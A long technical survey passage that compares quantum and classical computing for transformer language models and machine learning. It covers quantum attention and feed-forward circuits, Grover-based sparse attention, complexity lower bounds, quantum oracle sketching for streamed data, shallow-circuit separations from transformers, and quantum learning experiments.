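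Dividing by the sum of the exponentials is easier, because the squared amplitudes of any quantum state add up to 1. The circuit prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to e^(x/2), so their squares are proportional to e^x and equal the softmax weights. For scores of 0 and 1, the amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 1.65 and their squares are 0.27 and 0.73. The preparation succeeds only part of the time, so the computer needs amplitude amplification. It then converts the squares into a block encoding and multiplies them by the values.

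### Residual addition and layer normalization

After attention, the GPU adds the token's earlier vector to the result (a residual connection). It then subtracts the average of the entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation (layer normalization). Together, the two steps take about 3d operations per token, a tiny part of the total.

A quantum computer no longer has the earlier vector, because the circuit has already transformed it. Guo, Yu and colleagues run the loading circuit again and use an extra qubit to combine the two vectors, which adds their scaling factors together. Hadamard gates compute the average. The division needs no separate step, since a quantum state always has length 1. But the normalized vector is only one part of a larger state, and that part's amplitude is smaller when the entries vary less. The step also increases the scaling factor by √d, which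 is 100 for d = 10,000. So it takes almost no computation on a GPU, but substantially increases the number of repetitions a quantum computer needs.

### The feed-forward layer

The difficult part of the feed-forward layer is the nonlinear function between its two matrix multiplications. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. No linear operation can do this, because applying ReLU to 1 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 1, while applying it to their sum gives 0.

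Guo, Yu and colleagues use GELU, which many language models already use. GELU is smoother than ReLU, whose sharp corner a polynomial can't approximate efficiently. The circuit converts the amplitudes into the diagonal of a block-encoded matrix, applies the polynomial and converts the result back into amplitudes. Each time it does this, it has to prepare the input state repeatedly.

*Towards Fault-Tolerant Quantum Deep Learning* (2024) handles the nonlinear steps differently, by writing each number in binary in a group of qubits, next to the number's address, and calculating with those bits much as a classical chip would. Nonlinear functions then become ordinary arithmetic. However, the algorithm still has to turn the results back into amplitudes, which succeeds only with some probability, and it relies on repeated runs to estimate sums. Storing numbers in binary therefore avoids the obstacle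 that linearity poses for numbers stored as amplitudes, but it gives up the compactness that made amplitudes attractive.

### Why longer texts cost more

For one layer and one token, a GPU needs about Nd + d² operations. Under the conditions that Guo, Yu and colleagues consider favourable, their algorithm uses the block encodings about d^1.5 √N times.

The √N comes from the Frobenius norm of the input grid, which is the text's scaling factor with QRAM. If every token's vector is about equally long, each new token adds about the same amount to the square of the norm, so the norm grows as √N. A text 100 times as long then needs ten times as many uses. Guo, Yu and colleagues measured the norm in open models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, with random tokens and with exam questions, and found roughly this growth, though the norms varied widely in some models.

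Dividing the two costs gives a gain of √(N/d) + √(d/N). With d = 10,000, the gain is twofold for a text of 10,000 tokens and about tenfold for a million. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, including (log₂ N)², which is about 400 for a million tokens. But the norms of the weight matrices changed little with d in the larger models, and if they don't grow with d at all, the gain could be up to √d times larger (100 times for d = 10,000). Guo, Yu and colleagues call this a possible regime for an advantage and do not claim to have proved one.

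### Stacking the layers

A large model has dozens of layers, and attention in each layer needs the previous layer's vectors for all the tokens. A GPU computes those vectors once and stores them. For a quantum computer to avoid measuring anything, the second layer's circuit has to contain the first layer's circuit and rerun it every time it needs those vectors. The third layer does the same with the second. Even if each layer ran the one below it only twice, a 60-layer model would run its first layer about 10^18 times. The real number of runs per layer is much higher, since softmax alone takes ℓ² uses. Guo, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that chaining their circuits will in many cases make the amount of computation grow exponentially with the number of layers, and they leave open whether this can be avoided.

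Measuring between layers avoids the exponential growth. The computer reads out each token's vector, writes it into QRAM and starts the next layer from there. But at the accuracy used above, reading out each vector takes about nine million runs, far more than a tenfold or even thousandfold gain can offset. Errors also build up from layer to layer, although there is some evidence that language models can tolerate imprecise numbers.

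Other designs share this problem. Quantum Machine Learning Tutorial's *Recent Advancements* notes that, without such a readout, most quantum algorithms for transformers can handle only one layer or a small, fixed number of layers.

### Producing text one token at a time

Before a quantum computer can draw the next token, its circuit has to score every token in the vocabulary and apply softmax, so that the squared amplitudes match the model's probabilities. Guo, Yu and colleagues can do this for a single layer, but not for several layers without measurements in between. The random draw itself seems well suited to a quantum computer, because a measurement is already random.

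The draw also destroys the state, so the next token needs a new run. A GPU avoids most of the repeated work with a cache. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when the model adds a token, so the GPU stores them for every layer. For each new token, it computes one new query, key and value per layer and compares the new query with the stored keys. A quantum computer cannot cache keys and values as quantum states because it cannot copy those states, and using them generally changes them.

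A quantum computer could instead use a cache of ordinary numbers. A classical computer would calculate each new key and value and add them to the QRAM. This requires loading only 2d numbers per layer for each token, so the main obstacle would be the size of the memory rather than loading. For a million tokens with 10,000 entries per key, the keys of a single layer contain ten billion numbers. At eight bits each, they need over two thousand times the capacity of the largest of the small QRAMs that Jaques and Rattew consider useful. Many models compress their caches, but rarely by that much.

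### Searching for the tokens that matter

If engineers built such a memory, a quantum computer could use it for attention alone and leave the other steps to a GPU. *Beyond Classical Attention* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes this. Its lead author is a different Guo, and other papers often cite the first version under the name Gao. The method assumes that each token has high scores with at most k others. For each query, it uses Grover's search to find the keys whose scores exceed a threshold. Finding up to k of them among N takes about √(Nk) checks, and each check takes about d steps to calculate a score. The algorithm then computes the exponentials of those k scores and treats all the others as 1.

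For the whole text, this takes about N^1.5 k^0.5 d + Nkd steps, compared with N²d for comparing every pair. With a million tokens and k = 1,000, each query needs about 31,600 checks to find the keys and 1,000 calculations to score them. A classical computer that checks every key needs a million checks per query, so the gain is about 30-fold, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof also requires a wide gap between high and low scores. Every high score must be at least 2 log N, which is about 28 for a million tokens, and every other score must be zero or slightly below. An important token therefore gets at least N² times the weight of an unimportant one, or a trillion times for a million tokens. Real attention often concentrates on a few tokens, but it doesn't necessarily have such a gap.

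Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* that the overhead of quantum hardware rules out any practical benefit from this method, because it would help only with texts too long to process in a reasonable time.

GPUs can also exploit sparse attention. In tests reported in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026), full attention over 131,072 tokens took 628 milliseconds. When each query was given only 96 keys to attend to, attention took 3.9 milliseconds, which is 159 times faster. That time excludes finding the right keys, and the paper's own selection method gave poor results with so few keys, so a quantum computer would still have a search problem to solve. At this size, Grover's search would need about 36 times fewer steps than checking every key, but it would help only if each step were nearly as fast as a GPU's.

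*Sublinear Time Quantum Algorithm for Attention Approximation*, by Song, Xue and colleagues, presents a method that does not require a few high scores. It prepares a summary of the queries, keys and values, from which it can approximate the attention output for any token. The preparation time grows as √N, whereas classical approximations take about Nd steps. But it also grows as a power of s, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the attention scores. With a million tokens, d = 100 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives about 40 million steps if s is 10 and two billion if s is 100, compared with 100 million for the classical approximations. Both estimates leave out hidden factors, but the result clearly depends on how simple the attention patterns are.

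### Does classical attention need quadratic time?

The 30-fold gain assumes that a classical computer has to compare every pair of tokens. In 2023, Alman and Song gave a strong reason to think that it does, at least in the worst case. According to *H2O* (2023), their result is that no algorithm can approximate attention in substantially less than N² time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. Guo, Song and colleagues rely on the same hypothesis to argue that a classical search for all the high scores needs about N² time.

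SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables, built from clauses of k variables each, can be true. The hypothesis is that as k grows, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted SETH in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another such algorithm for k = 3, which an internal Claude model found.

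Alman and Song showed that a fast attention algorithm would lead to a fast algorithm for k-SAT. This was evidence against fast attention only while fast algorithms for k-SAT seemed impossible. Their theorem is still correct, but it no longer rules out fast attention. It also doesn't work in reverse, so the new k-SAT algorithms don't provide a faster way to compute attention. Nor do these algorithms have any direct practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

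A similar lower bound might be provable from a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) sets out this conjecture, which concerns two sets of n vectors made of zeros and ones. The conjecture is that finding out whether some vector in one set is perpendicular to some vector in the other takes about n² time, even when the vectors are short. This problem resembles comparing queries with keys. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. Still, the refutation removed one of the main reasons to believe it. Another common reason for trusting such conjectures is that many people have looked for faster algorithms and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a previously unposted text from two years earlier that gives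 this reason for believing two other running-time conjectures, but the blogger now calls that text dated.

Nobody currently knows whether classical attention needs quadratic time. Grover's search provably beats any classical search that can only check entries one by one, but keys are vectors that a classical computer can sort, group and compress before a query arrives. Guo, Song and colleagues also give a classical algorithm that does this with a geometric data structure. It takes about N^1.5 steps for vectors with four entries, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the vectors get longer. With 128 entries and a million tokens, it reduces the main term of the step count by only about 20%, and the factors left out of that term would outweigh the saving. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) points out that a method that never writes out the full table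 of scores could in principle take only about Nd steps. A quantum advantage in attention therefore has to be judged against the best known classical methods, which may improve.

### Quantum language models that are not copies

A large enough fault-tolerant quantum computer could still run any existing transformer exactly, by storing every number in binary and imitating classical logic gates. It would produce the same text as a GPU, but far more slowly, and it would need an enormous number of qubits. The obstacles are to making the quantum version faster.

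A designer can also build a model around operations that suit qubits instead of reproducing a trained transformer. *Quantum Phase Recognition via Quantum Attention Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes designs based on quantum linear algebra, like that of Guo, Yu and colleagues, from designs that use trainable quantum circuits to produce queries, keys, values or attention scores. Its own model is of the second kind and calculates attention from measured correlations between qubits. The model uses this attention to recognize phases of quantum matter, so its input is already quantum and needs no conversion from text.

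In language models, replacing components with quantum circuits doesn't automatically remove the heavy computation that attention requires. *Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes an early design, QSANN, that still needs a quadratic amount of classical computation. The hope is that its quantum circuits might find relationships between words that classical vectors miss. A later design, QSAN, computes the attention scores entirely on the quantum processor and uses extra qubits to avoid intermediate measurements. Such models have their own weights and must learn language from scratch, so the success of classical transformers doesn't show that they can be trained or that they will learn anything useful.

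## Proofs about memory: learning from streamed data with few qubits

Most of the quantum algorithms described so far need a stored copy of the data, usually in a QRAM that grows with the dataset. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) avoid this storage in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. In their method, a quantum computer reads ordinary data one sample at a time, discards each sample after use, and needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N, where N is the size of the problem. They proved that a classical machine given the same number of samples needs almost N units of memory for some tasks. The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture about computing time, so it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time to calculate between samples.

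### Building a query from samples

Suppose a table has N entries, each 0 or 1, and f(x) is the value of entry x. Many quantum algorithms look up such a table with a phase oracle, an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude of every x for which f(x) = 1, as the check in Grover's search does for the marked entry. Each use of the oracle is a query. Here the computer doesn't have the table and only receives samples, each a randomly chosen x with its value f(x).

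Flipping the sign of an amplitude means rotating it in the complex plane by π (180 degrees). Quantum oracle sketching does this in many small rotations. To build one query from M samples, the computer repeats three steps.

1. It reads a sample, x and f(x).
2. If f(x) = 1, it turns the amplitude of basis state x by an angle of πN/M. It leaves all other amplitudes alone.
3. It discards the sample.

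Each x appears about M/N times in the stream, so the total angle is about (M/N) × (πN/M) = π where f(x) = 1 and zero where f(x) = 0, as the phase oracle requires.

The number of appearances is random, so each angle typically misses π by about π√(N/M). The error of the whole operation shrinks faster, in proportion to N/M. Nothing records which samples arrived, so the computer behaves like an average over all possible streams, in which angles that are slightly too large cancel angles that are slightly too small. Zhao and colleagues prove that 2π²N/ε samples keep the error of one query below ε.

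This works because each sample affects only one basis state. With general random rotations, errors spread between states, and a single query takes on the order of N² samples. With that many samples, a classical machine with little memory could solve many of the same problems.

An algorithm that makes Q queries with a total error of ε must keep each query's error below ε/Q. Each query then takes about NQ/ε samples, and the whole algorithm takes about NQ²/ε. Every query needs fresh samples because the computer stores no description of the oracle that it could reuse. Zhao and colleagues also proved that the factor Q² is unavoidable in general.

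For N = 1,000, Q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula NQ²/ε gives one million samples. The constant 2π² raises this to about 20 million, or two million per query. During each query, every entry appears about 2,000 times, and each appearance turns its amplitude by at most 0.0016 radians. Ten qubits are enough to hold x, but a classical machine would receive all 1,000 entries after about 7,500 samples on average, and could store the whole table in 125 bytes. Oracle sketching therefore saves a useful amount of memory only when N is enormous.

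Zhao and colleagues extended the method to vectors and sparse matrices, so it can supply the quantum states and block encodings that algorithms like HHL need. The number of samples still grows as NQ²/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The method tolerates noisy and correlated data, but if the stream repeats each piece of information R times, the computer needs R times as many samples.

### Reading the answer with classical shadows

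A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, such as a positive weight for "superb" in a film review and a negative one for "dull". It adds up the weights of the features in a new item and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The quantum algorithm produces these weights as the amplitudes of a quantum state, and measuring that state directly would give only their squared sizes, not their signs. A squared overlap of 0.36 between the weights and a new review could come from an overlap of 0.6, which predicts a positive review, or −0.6, which predicts a negative one.

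The Hadamard test recovers the sign of the overlap by interference. It uses an extra qubit to combine the two states, and measuring that qubit gives 0 with probability (1 + overlap)/2. That probability is 80% for an overlap of 0.6 and 20% for −0.6.

Zhao and colleagues combine this test with classical shadows to avoid a new quantum run for every review. A classical shadow is a list of results from preparing the same state many times and measuring it in randomly chosen ways. An ordinary computer can later use the list to estimate many properties of the state, including ones chosen after the measurements. The size of the resulting classical model is a power of log D, where D is the number of features, and the model can label any number of new items. The model doesn't violate Holevo's bound, because it doesn't contain all D weights in readable form. It gives reliable answers only for items that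 have few nonzero features and are not too close to the boundary between the two classes.

### Why a classical machine needs more memory

The lower bound starts from an artificial task, determining some property of a table f from noisy samples. Zhao and colleagues scatter each useful piece of information across blocks of N samples, so a machine has to combine data from one block with data from the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from block to block. A stream of M samples has about M/N blocks, so the machine can collect at most about S × M/N useful bits.

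Let Q_C be the number of queries a classical algorithm would need to find the property if it could look up f directly. The classical machine must collect at least about Q_C bits, so its memory M times its number of samples S must be at least on the order of N × Q_C. If it gets only the NQ² samples that the quantum computer uses at a fixed error, its memory must be at least on the order of Q_C/Q².

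By this formula, a quantum computer has a memory advantage only if it reduces the number of queries more than quadratically. Grover's search reduces it exactly quadratically, so the formula gives N/N = 1, which means no advantage. Zhao and colleagues therefore use Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one table is correlated with the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a fixed number of queries, while a classical one needs almost N.

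They then encode Forrelation in more practical tasks, much as Harrow and colleagues encoded quantum computations in systems of equations. So the datasets that are provably hard for classical machines are artificial. The quantum algorithm works on every dataset that meets the theorems' conditions, and any classical algorithm that does the same needs the large memory. But a classical algorithm designed for film reviews doesn't have to work on datasets that encode Forrelation, so the theorems don't establish how much memory it needs.

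A quantum memory advantage doesn't require a structured data stream. *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (Bouland, Ding and Jain, 2026) points out that Zhao and colleagues' lower bound uses samples drawn in structured blocks, and proves an exponential memory advantage for a stream that lists the values of a random function in a completely random order. The task is to find a codeword of an error-correcting code such that the function equals 1 at every position of the codeword, which has no direct use in machine learning.

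For other problems, random order removes the advantage. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) discusses a stream that contains the bits of a hidden string and claims about whether pairs of those bits are equal. The machine must decide whether the claims are all true or all false. If the n bits come first, a classical machine has to remember about √n of them, while a quantum computer needs only about log n qubits. In random order, a claim soon arrives, and the classical machine can remember that one claim and wait for its two bits.

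Voronova also constructed a problem in which a small quantum memory succeeds only because the data keep arriving. Each answer requires a measurement that destroys the stored state, which the computer then rebuilds from later data. If all the data come before the questions, answering m questions takes on the order of m qubits, at least for m up to √N. So a quantum memory cannot in general serve as a compact database for repeated queries.

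Gülbahar (2026), in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation*, applies oracle sketching to a network of N sensors. The receiver must estimate how often neighbouring sensors disagree, but it gets the list of neighbouring pairs only after the sensors' reports are gone. In the worst case, a classical receiver needs at least on the order of √N bits, while a quantum receiver needs about log N qubits and classical bits. If a classical receiver has the list in advance, it can track only a few of the pairs, so it also needs only about log N bits.

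### What the theorems cover

Zhao and colleagues prove their main results for three tasks.

| Task | Each sample contains | The machine must output | Quantum memory | Classical memory that is too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with N unknowns | One nonzero entry of A and one entry of b | An overall property of the solution, such as the heat produced in a power grid | A power of log N | N^0.99 |
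| Classification with N items and D features | One item's features and its label | The label of a new item | A power of log D | D^0.99 |
| Dimension reduction with N items and D features | One item's features | The new item's position along the main direction of variation | A power of log D | D^0.99 |

In all three tasks, the quantum computer uses about N samples, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent 0.99 can be replaced by any constant below 1. The data must be sparse, and the first two tasks also require a small condition number. Dimension reduction requires that the main direction stand out clearly from the second, and it needs a rough initial guess at the main direction.

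In these static tasks, a classical machine with too little memory might still succeed by reading more samples. A second set of theorems covers data that change while the underlying rule stays approximately the same. For instance, reviewers may adopt new expressions, but the classifier still has to separate praise from complaint. If the dataset changes often enough, a classical machine below the memory limit needs a number of samples that grows faster than any fixed power of N, because it can't collect enough information before the data change. The quantum computer still needs only about N samples.

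The advantage can't be larger than this, because a classical machine with memory of order N, up to logarithmic factors, can store the whole dataset and simulate the small quantum computer.

### Simulations on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the saving on real data, including film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and RNA measurements from about 68,000 individual blood cells. The two tasks were to predict an item's category, such as whether a review was positive, and to find the main direction of variation in the data.

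They did not simulate the full quantum algorithm, because classical computers cannot simulate long circuits on about 60 qubits. Since the algorithm is proven to converge to the exact solution of each task, they computed that solution classically instead. Separate simulations of oracle sketching on small tables, vectors and matrices agreed closely with the predicted number of samples.

Machine size here means the largest number of memory units in use at any time, where a unit is one logical qubit for the quantum computer and one stored number for a classical machine. For classification with N items and D features, the quantum computer needs 2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4 qubits, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in a row or column and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50,000 items, 100,000 features and s = 1,000, that is 36 + 10 + 4 = 50 qubits. Doubling the number of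 features adds two qubits, while a classical streaming method that keeps one weight per feature would go from storing 100,000 numbers to 200,000.

At equal performance, the quantum computer used fewer than 60 logical qubits. Zhao and colleagues report that this is about six orders of magnitude below the memory size of methods that store every nonzero entry, either classically or in QRAM, and about four below that of the classical streaming methods they tested. The streaming methods saved memory by randomly merging features or by tracking only the most important ones exactly. The best was up to 7 percentage points more accurate than simple merging at medium memory sizes, but almost no more accurate at the largest sizes. The appendix gives a more cautious minimum for the film reviews and blood cells. Every streaming method needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result there,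 which on its own establishes a ratio of only about 170 stored numbers per qubit.

Qubits and stored numbers are also not equivalent units. A stored number usually takes 32 or 64 bits, so this count understates the classical memory. But it also ignores quantum error correction. If each logical qubit needs a thousand physical qubits, 60 logical qubits would require 60,000 physical ones, whereas 100,000 32-bit weights fit into 400 kilobytes.

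The comparison left out methods tuned to a particular dataset. It also left out a classical algorithm that needs very little memory but takes extremely long to run. The quantum and classical methods had to predict only one item at a time, so the simulations did not test the reusable models that classical shadows can provide. Every method could use as many samples and as much time as it needed. Zhao and colleagues expect the quantum method to need more samples than the classical streaming methods, and they acknowledge that their proven bounds would give impractical numbers for these datasets.

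*Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (Li, Nehru and colleagues, 2026) makes similar size estimates for three datasets of normal and malicious network traffic. Oracle sketching was again far smaller than storing the nonzero entries. But removing rare features sometimes made the classical streaming method very small as well. Its size depends only on the number of features, while the quantum size also grows with the number of items. For example, with 100,000 items, 50 features and one feature present in every item, the paper's formula gives 52 qubits, while the streaming method stores 50 numbers.

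### Running the method on a real machine

The quantum computer has to preserve its state while the entire stream passes through. Markidis (2026) notes in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* that it must also accept new samples in the middle of a calculation. Today's quantum computing services mostly run circuits that users submit in advance, and do not generally offer both capabilities.

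Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer collects the samples and compiles them into a circuit beforehand. This version loses the proven memory advantage because the classical computer has to store the circuit, but it can still be used to test how many samples an application needs. Markidis used the algorithm to match each of 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight mutated copies of each of four originals, with another from the same original. In a simulation with one query and no hardware errors, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy. That is about half the number of short DNA segments in the dataset, so getting a useful answer may take far fewer samples than building an accurate oracle.

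The circuits were still very long. For a smaller set of eight sequences, which needed nine qubits, 1,024 samples produced a circuit about 1.09 million layers deep. Merging repeated turns of the same amplitude reduced this to between 418,000 and 962,000 layers, depending on the number of queries. Each remaining turn took roughly 1,000 layers, because the circuit must single out one of 512 basis states. A better compiler could reduce that number, but Markidis considers the method impractical on current devices.

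A fault-tolerant computer could run such circuits, but the time needed to read the data would limit the benefit. In the worked example, the proven bound requires about 20,000 samples per table entry. At a million samples a second, a quantum computer could process a table of about 1.6 billion bits in a year, and that table would fit in 200 megabytes of ordinary memory. Fewer samples may be enough, and Zhao and colleagues suggest running many of the small turns in parallel.

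### What this would change for AI

The proven gain is in memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with memory of order N would take about as long as the quantum computer, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. The quantum computer is much faster only when compared with the best known classical methods that have too little memory to store the problem.

*Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, the lead author's account on Quantum Frontiers, claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, though this would also require datasets and processing times on the scale of the universe. A more realistic use is an experiment that produces more data than anyone can keep. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, generates petabytes an hour, and researchers keep perhaps one event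 in 100,000. But to use all of that data, a quantum computer would have to take in at least 280 gigabytes a second.

The classification and dimension-reduction theorems concern linear models, which are much simpler than transformers. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

Removing the need to store the dataset would save little memory in language model training, though this is an inference and not a result from the paper. Training already streams text in batches, so the GPUs never hold the whole dataset. Most of their memory holds the model's parameters, the gradients and other numbers used to update them, and the activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer.

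Oracle sketching can also replace the stored weights of a linear classifier, because those weights are the solution of a single linear system, which a quantum computer can prepare as a state. None of these theorems shows how to use a few qubits to replace the weights of a transformer language model, which come from a long series of nonlinear updates.

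## Proofs about what each kind of model can compute or learn

A quantum computer might do something that a transformer cannot, even if it can't run a transformer efficiently. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) proves two results of this kind without relying on any conjecture. Both concern shallow quantum circuits, whose depth (the number of successive layers of gates) stays fixed or grows extremely slowly as the input gets longer. Both also depend on severe limits placed on the language model.

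### Even blocks and diffusion language models

The first result concerns diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In each round, a scheduler picks the tokens to reveal, and a denoiser draws a value for each. The denoiser uses everything from earlier rounds, but it draws the tokens within a round independently of each other.

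The task is to produce n random bits, divided into blocks, so that every block contains an even number of 1s. A quantum circuit can do this in a few layers. For a block of three qubits, it uses Hadamard gates and measurements of neighbouring qubits to prepare a state such as an equal combination of 000 and 111. Another Hadamard gate on each qubit then gives every three-bit string one contribution from 000 and one from 111. The two contributions cancel if the string has an odd number of 1s and add up if it has an even number. Measuring the qubits therefore gives 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability ¼.

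A diffusion model can finish a block in two ways. If it draws the last two bits in the same round, they are independent fair bits, so the total is even only half the time. If it leaves a single bit for last, the denoiser has to work out whether the other bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this for long blocks, and neither can shallow circuits of the somewhat stronger gates that Arunachalam and colleagues allow.

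The theorem assumes that the number of rounds and the depth of the scheduler and denoiser are fixed. It also assumes that the model revises at most n^0.9 tokens and writes at most n^0.9 tokens of chain-of-thought, which is intermediate work that it discards at the end. The chain-of-thought limit matters because intermediate work can coordinate bits that the model draws in the same round. A small number of these tokens can't coordinate enough blocks. ChatGPT 5.5 helped to prove this step.

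With n tokens of chain-of-thought, the task becomes easy. The model first draws a random working bit for every position. In the next round, it sets each output bit to 1 if the working bit at that position differs from the next one in its block, where the first position follows the last. The working bits change value an even number of times around this loop, so every block has an even number of 1s. Each output bit depends on only two working bits, and all the allowed strings are equally likely.

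A deeper denoiser also removes the separation, because it can add up the earlier bits in pairs to find the last one. A fixed-depth denoiser can also find it if its circuit has majority-vote gates. According to earlier results that Arunachalam and colleagues summarize, transformers with long enough vectors and precise enough numbers can match such circuits. Most real diffusion language models use a transformer as the denoiser, so the theorem may not apply to them even without chain-of-thought. An ordinary laptop can do the task by drawing all but one bit of each block at random and calculating the last.

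### Looking up one table after another

The second result concerns transformers that write from left to right. It builds on *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024), which studies a task where the model looks up a number in one table, looks up the result in a second table, and so on. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with L layers can't perform L such steps unless its vectors grow as a power of the input length. Adding one layer makes the task exponentially easier.

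Arunachalam and colleagues put many copies of the tables in the input and require the answer to be 0 unless all the copies agree. A quantum circuit can't duplicate its input without extra resources, so it uses these copies to check every possible chain of lookups in parallel. A single large classical AND gate then combines the checks. The depth of the quantum part grows only as log log n. A transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows as a power of n. Width here means the number of attention heads times the length of each head's vectors times the bits per number.

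Arunachalam and colleagues use a circuit made of NOT gates and gates that flip one bit depending on others. These gates all turn plain bits into plain bits, so the circuit doesn't use interference, and a classical circuit could take the same steps at about the same depth. The result therefore separates shallow circuits from transformers that must answer immediately. Although they present it as a quantum separation, it is not evidence that quantum effects help.

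The inputs in the proof are also far longer than any used in practice. A model with 10,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each has a width of 160,000. Even for a two-layer model of that width, the proof's hard inputs would be more than 10^300 tokens long. The exponent of n in the width bound also shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows.

This bound applies only to models that use no chain-of-thought. A model that writes down the result of each lookup can do one lookup at a time, so it doesn't need a new layer for each table. Chen and colleagues proved that chain-of-thought makes one such task exponentially easier. Arunachalam and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't hold without the limits on chain-of-thought, and that both tasks may be easy for language models that use a reasonable amount of it. They describe the separations as entirely theoretical and the tasks as ad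 hoc.

### Learning from quantum states

The evidence for a quantum advantage in learning is much stronger when the data are quantum states. Huang, Broughton and colleagues tested such an advantage on Google's Sycamore processor in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2022).

The experimenters chose a secret pattern that gave each of n qubits a measurement direction (X, Y or Z) or left the qubit out. They then prepared many copies of a state that depended on this pattern. Each measurement of a qubit gives either + or −. Measuring the qubits in the secret directions would give an even number of minuses 97.5% of the time for some states, and an odd number 97.5% of the time for others. For any other pattern, even and odd would be equally likely. After all the measurements, the experimenters announced two patterns, and the learner had to say which was the secret one.

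A conventional learner measures one copy at a time and has to choose the measurement directions before knowing the candidates. If the pattern uses all 20 qubits, random directions match it about once in 3.5 billion (3^20) attempts. Better-chosen measurements need fewer attempts, but Huang and colleagues proved that every conventional strategy needs on the order of 2^n copies for n qubits, however much computing power it uses afterwards.

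The quantum learner stores one copy and measures it jointly with the next. Measuring a qubit in direction X disturbs its result in direction Z. But a joint measurement of two qubits can reveal whether their results would agree in X and also whether they would agree in Z. The learner can therefore test every pattern on a single pair of copies. On a perfect machine, the two copies are both even or both odd about 95% of the time for the secret pattern and half the time for any other, so a few pairs are enough regardless of the number of qubits.

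The largest test used 20 qubits for the state and 20 as memory. *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* (McClean and Huang, 2022) reports that the quantum learner needed 10,000 times fewer measurements than a conventional learner to reach 70% accuracy. The 2021 preprint of the same title, by Huang, Broughton and colleagues, adds that the conventional method could not reach 70% with 5,000 experiments on ten or more qubits. The advantage at 20 qubits therefore rests on a calculation of what a conventional learner would need, not on a direct comparison. The quantum learner succeeded even though the machine misread individual qubits 3% to 7% of the time.

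Part of the learner was an ordinary neural network. The researchers trained it on noiseless simulations of fewer than eight qubits, then used it to interpret the joint measurements for up to 20 qubits. In a second task, they used a classical program to group unknown physical processes by whether they had a certain symmetry under time reversal. The program separated the two groups in data from the quantum method but not in data from conventional measurements.

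Huang and colleagues also proved an exponential advantage for finding the principal component of an unknown quantum state. This does not contradict Tang's classical algorithm for principal component analysis, which requires that a computer can look up the entries of the matrix. Here the matrix describes an unknown state, and measuring its entries precisely enough would take exponentially many experiments.

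None of this applies to text or images, which any computer can reread without using them up. McClean and Huang also call the experiment "contrived", because the researchers produced the state themselves and then pretended not to know it. A practical version would need sensors that can transfer quantum states from nature into a quantum computer. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) works toward this with a general method for designing such sensing experiments and proving how large their advantage is.

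### Generating data that classical computers cannot

Generative models, such as language models, learn from examples and then produce new ones. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) introduces quantum models that learn from ordinary strings of bits. A classical computer can train these models efficiently, but if standard conjectures hold, no classical computer can efficiently generate outputs from all of them.

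Quantum models that are hard to simulate classically are often hard to train too, for instance because of barren plateaus, where the gradients become exponentially small. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a special family of circuits. Each model takes an input string and produces a random output string. The circuit is easier to simulate classically when the input has many 1s, and hardest when it is all 0s. Learning the parameters depends on having training data that cover many kinds of input. Once a classical computer has found the parameters, a quantum computer can use them to generate outputs for the hardest input.

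The circuits are wide and shallow, but Huang and colleagues proved that sampling from one is equivalent to sampling from a narrower, deeper circuit. A processor with 68 physical qubits and a depth of 12 could therefore sample from a shallow model with 68 × 12 = 816 qubits. As the models grew, the quantum version matched the target distribution much better than transformers and decision trees trained on the same data.

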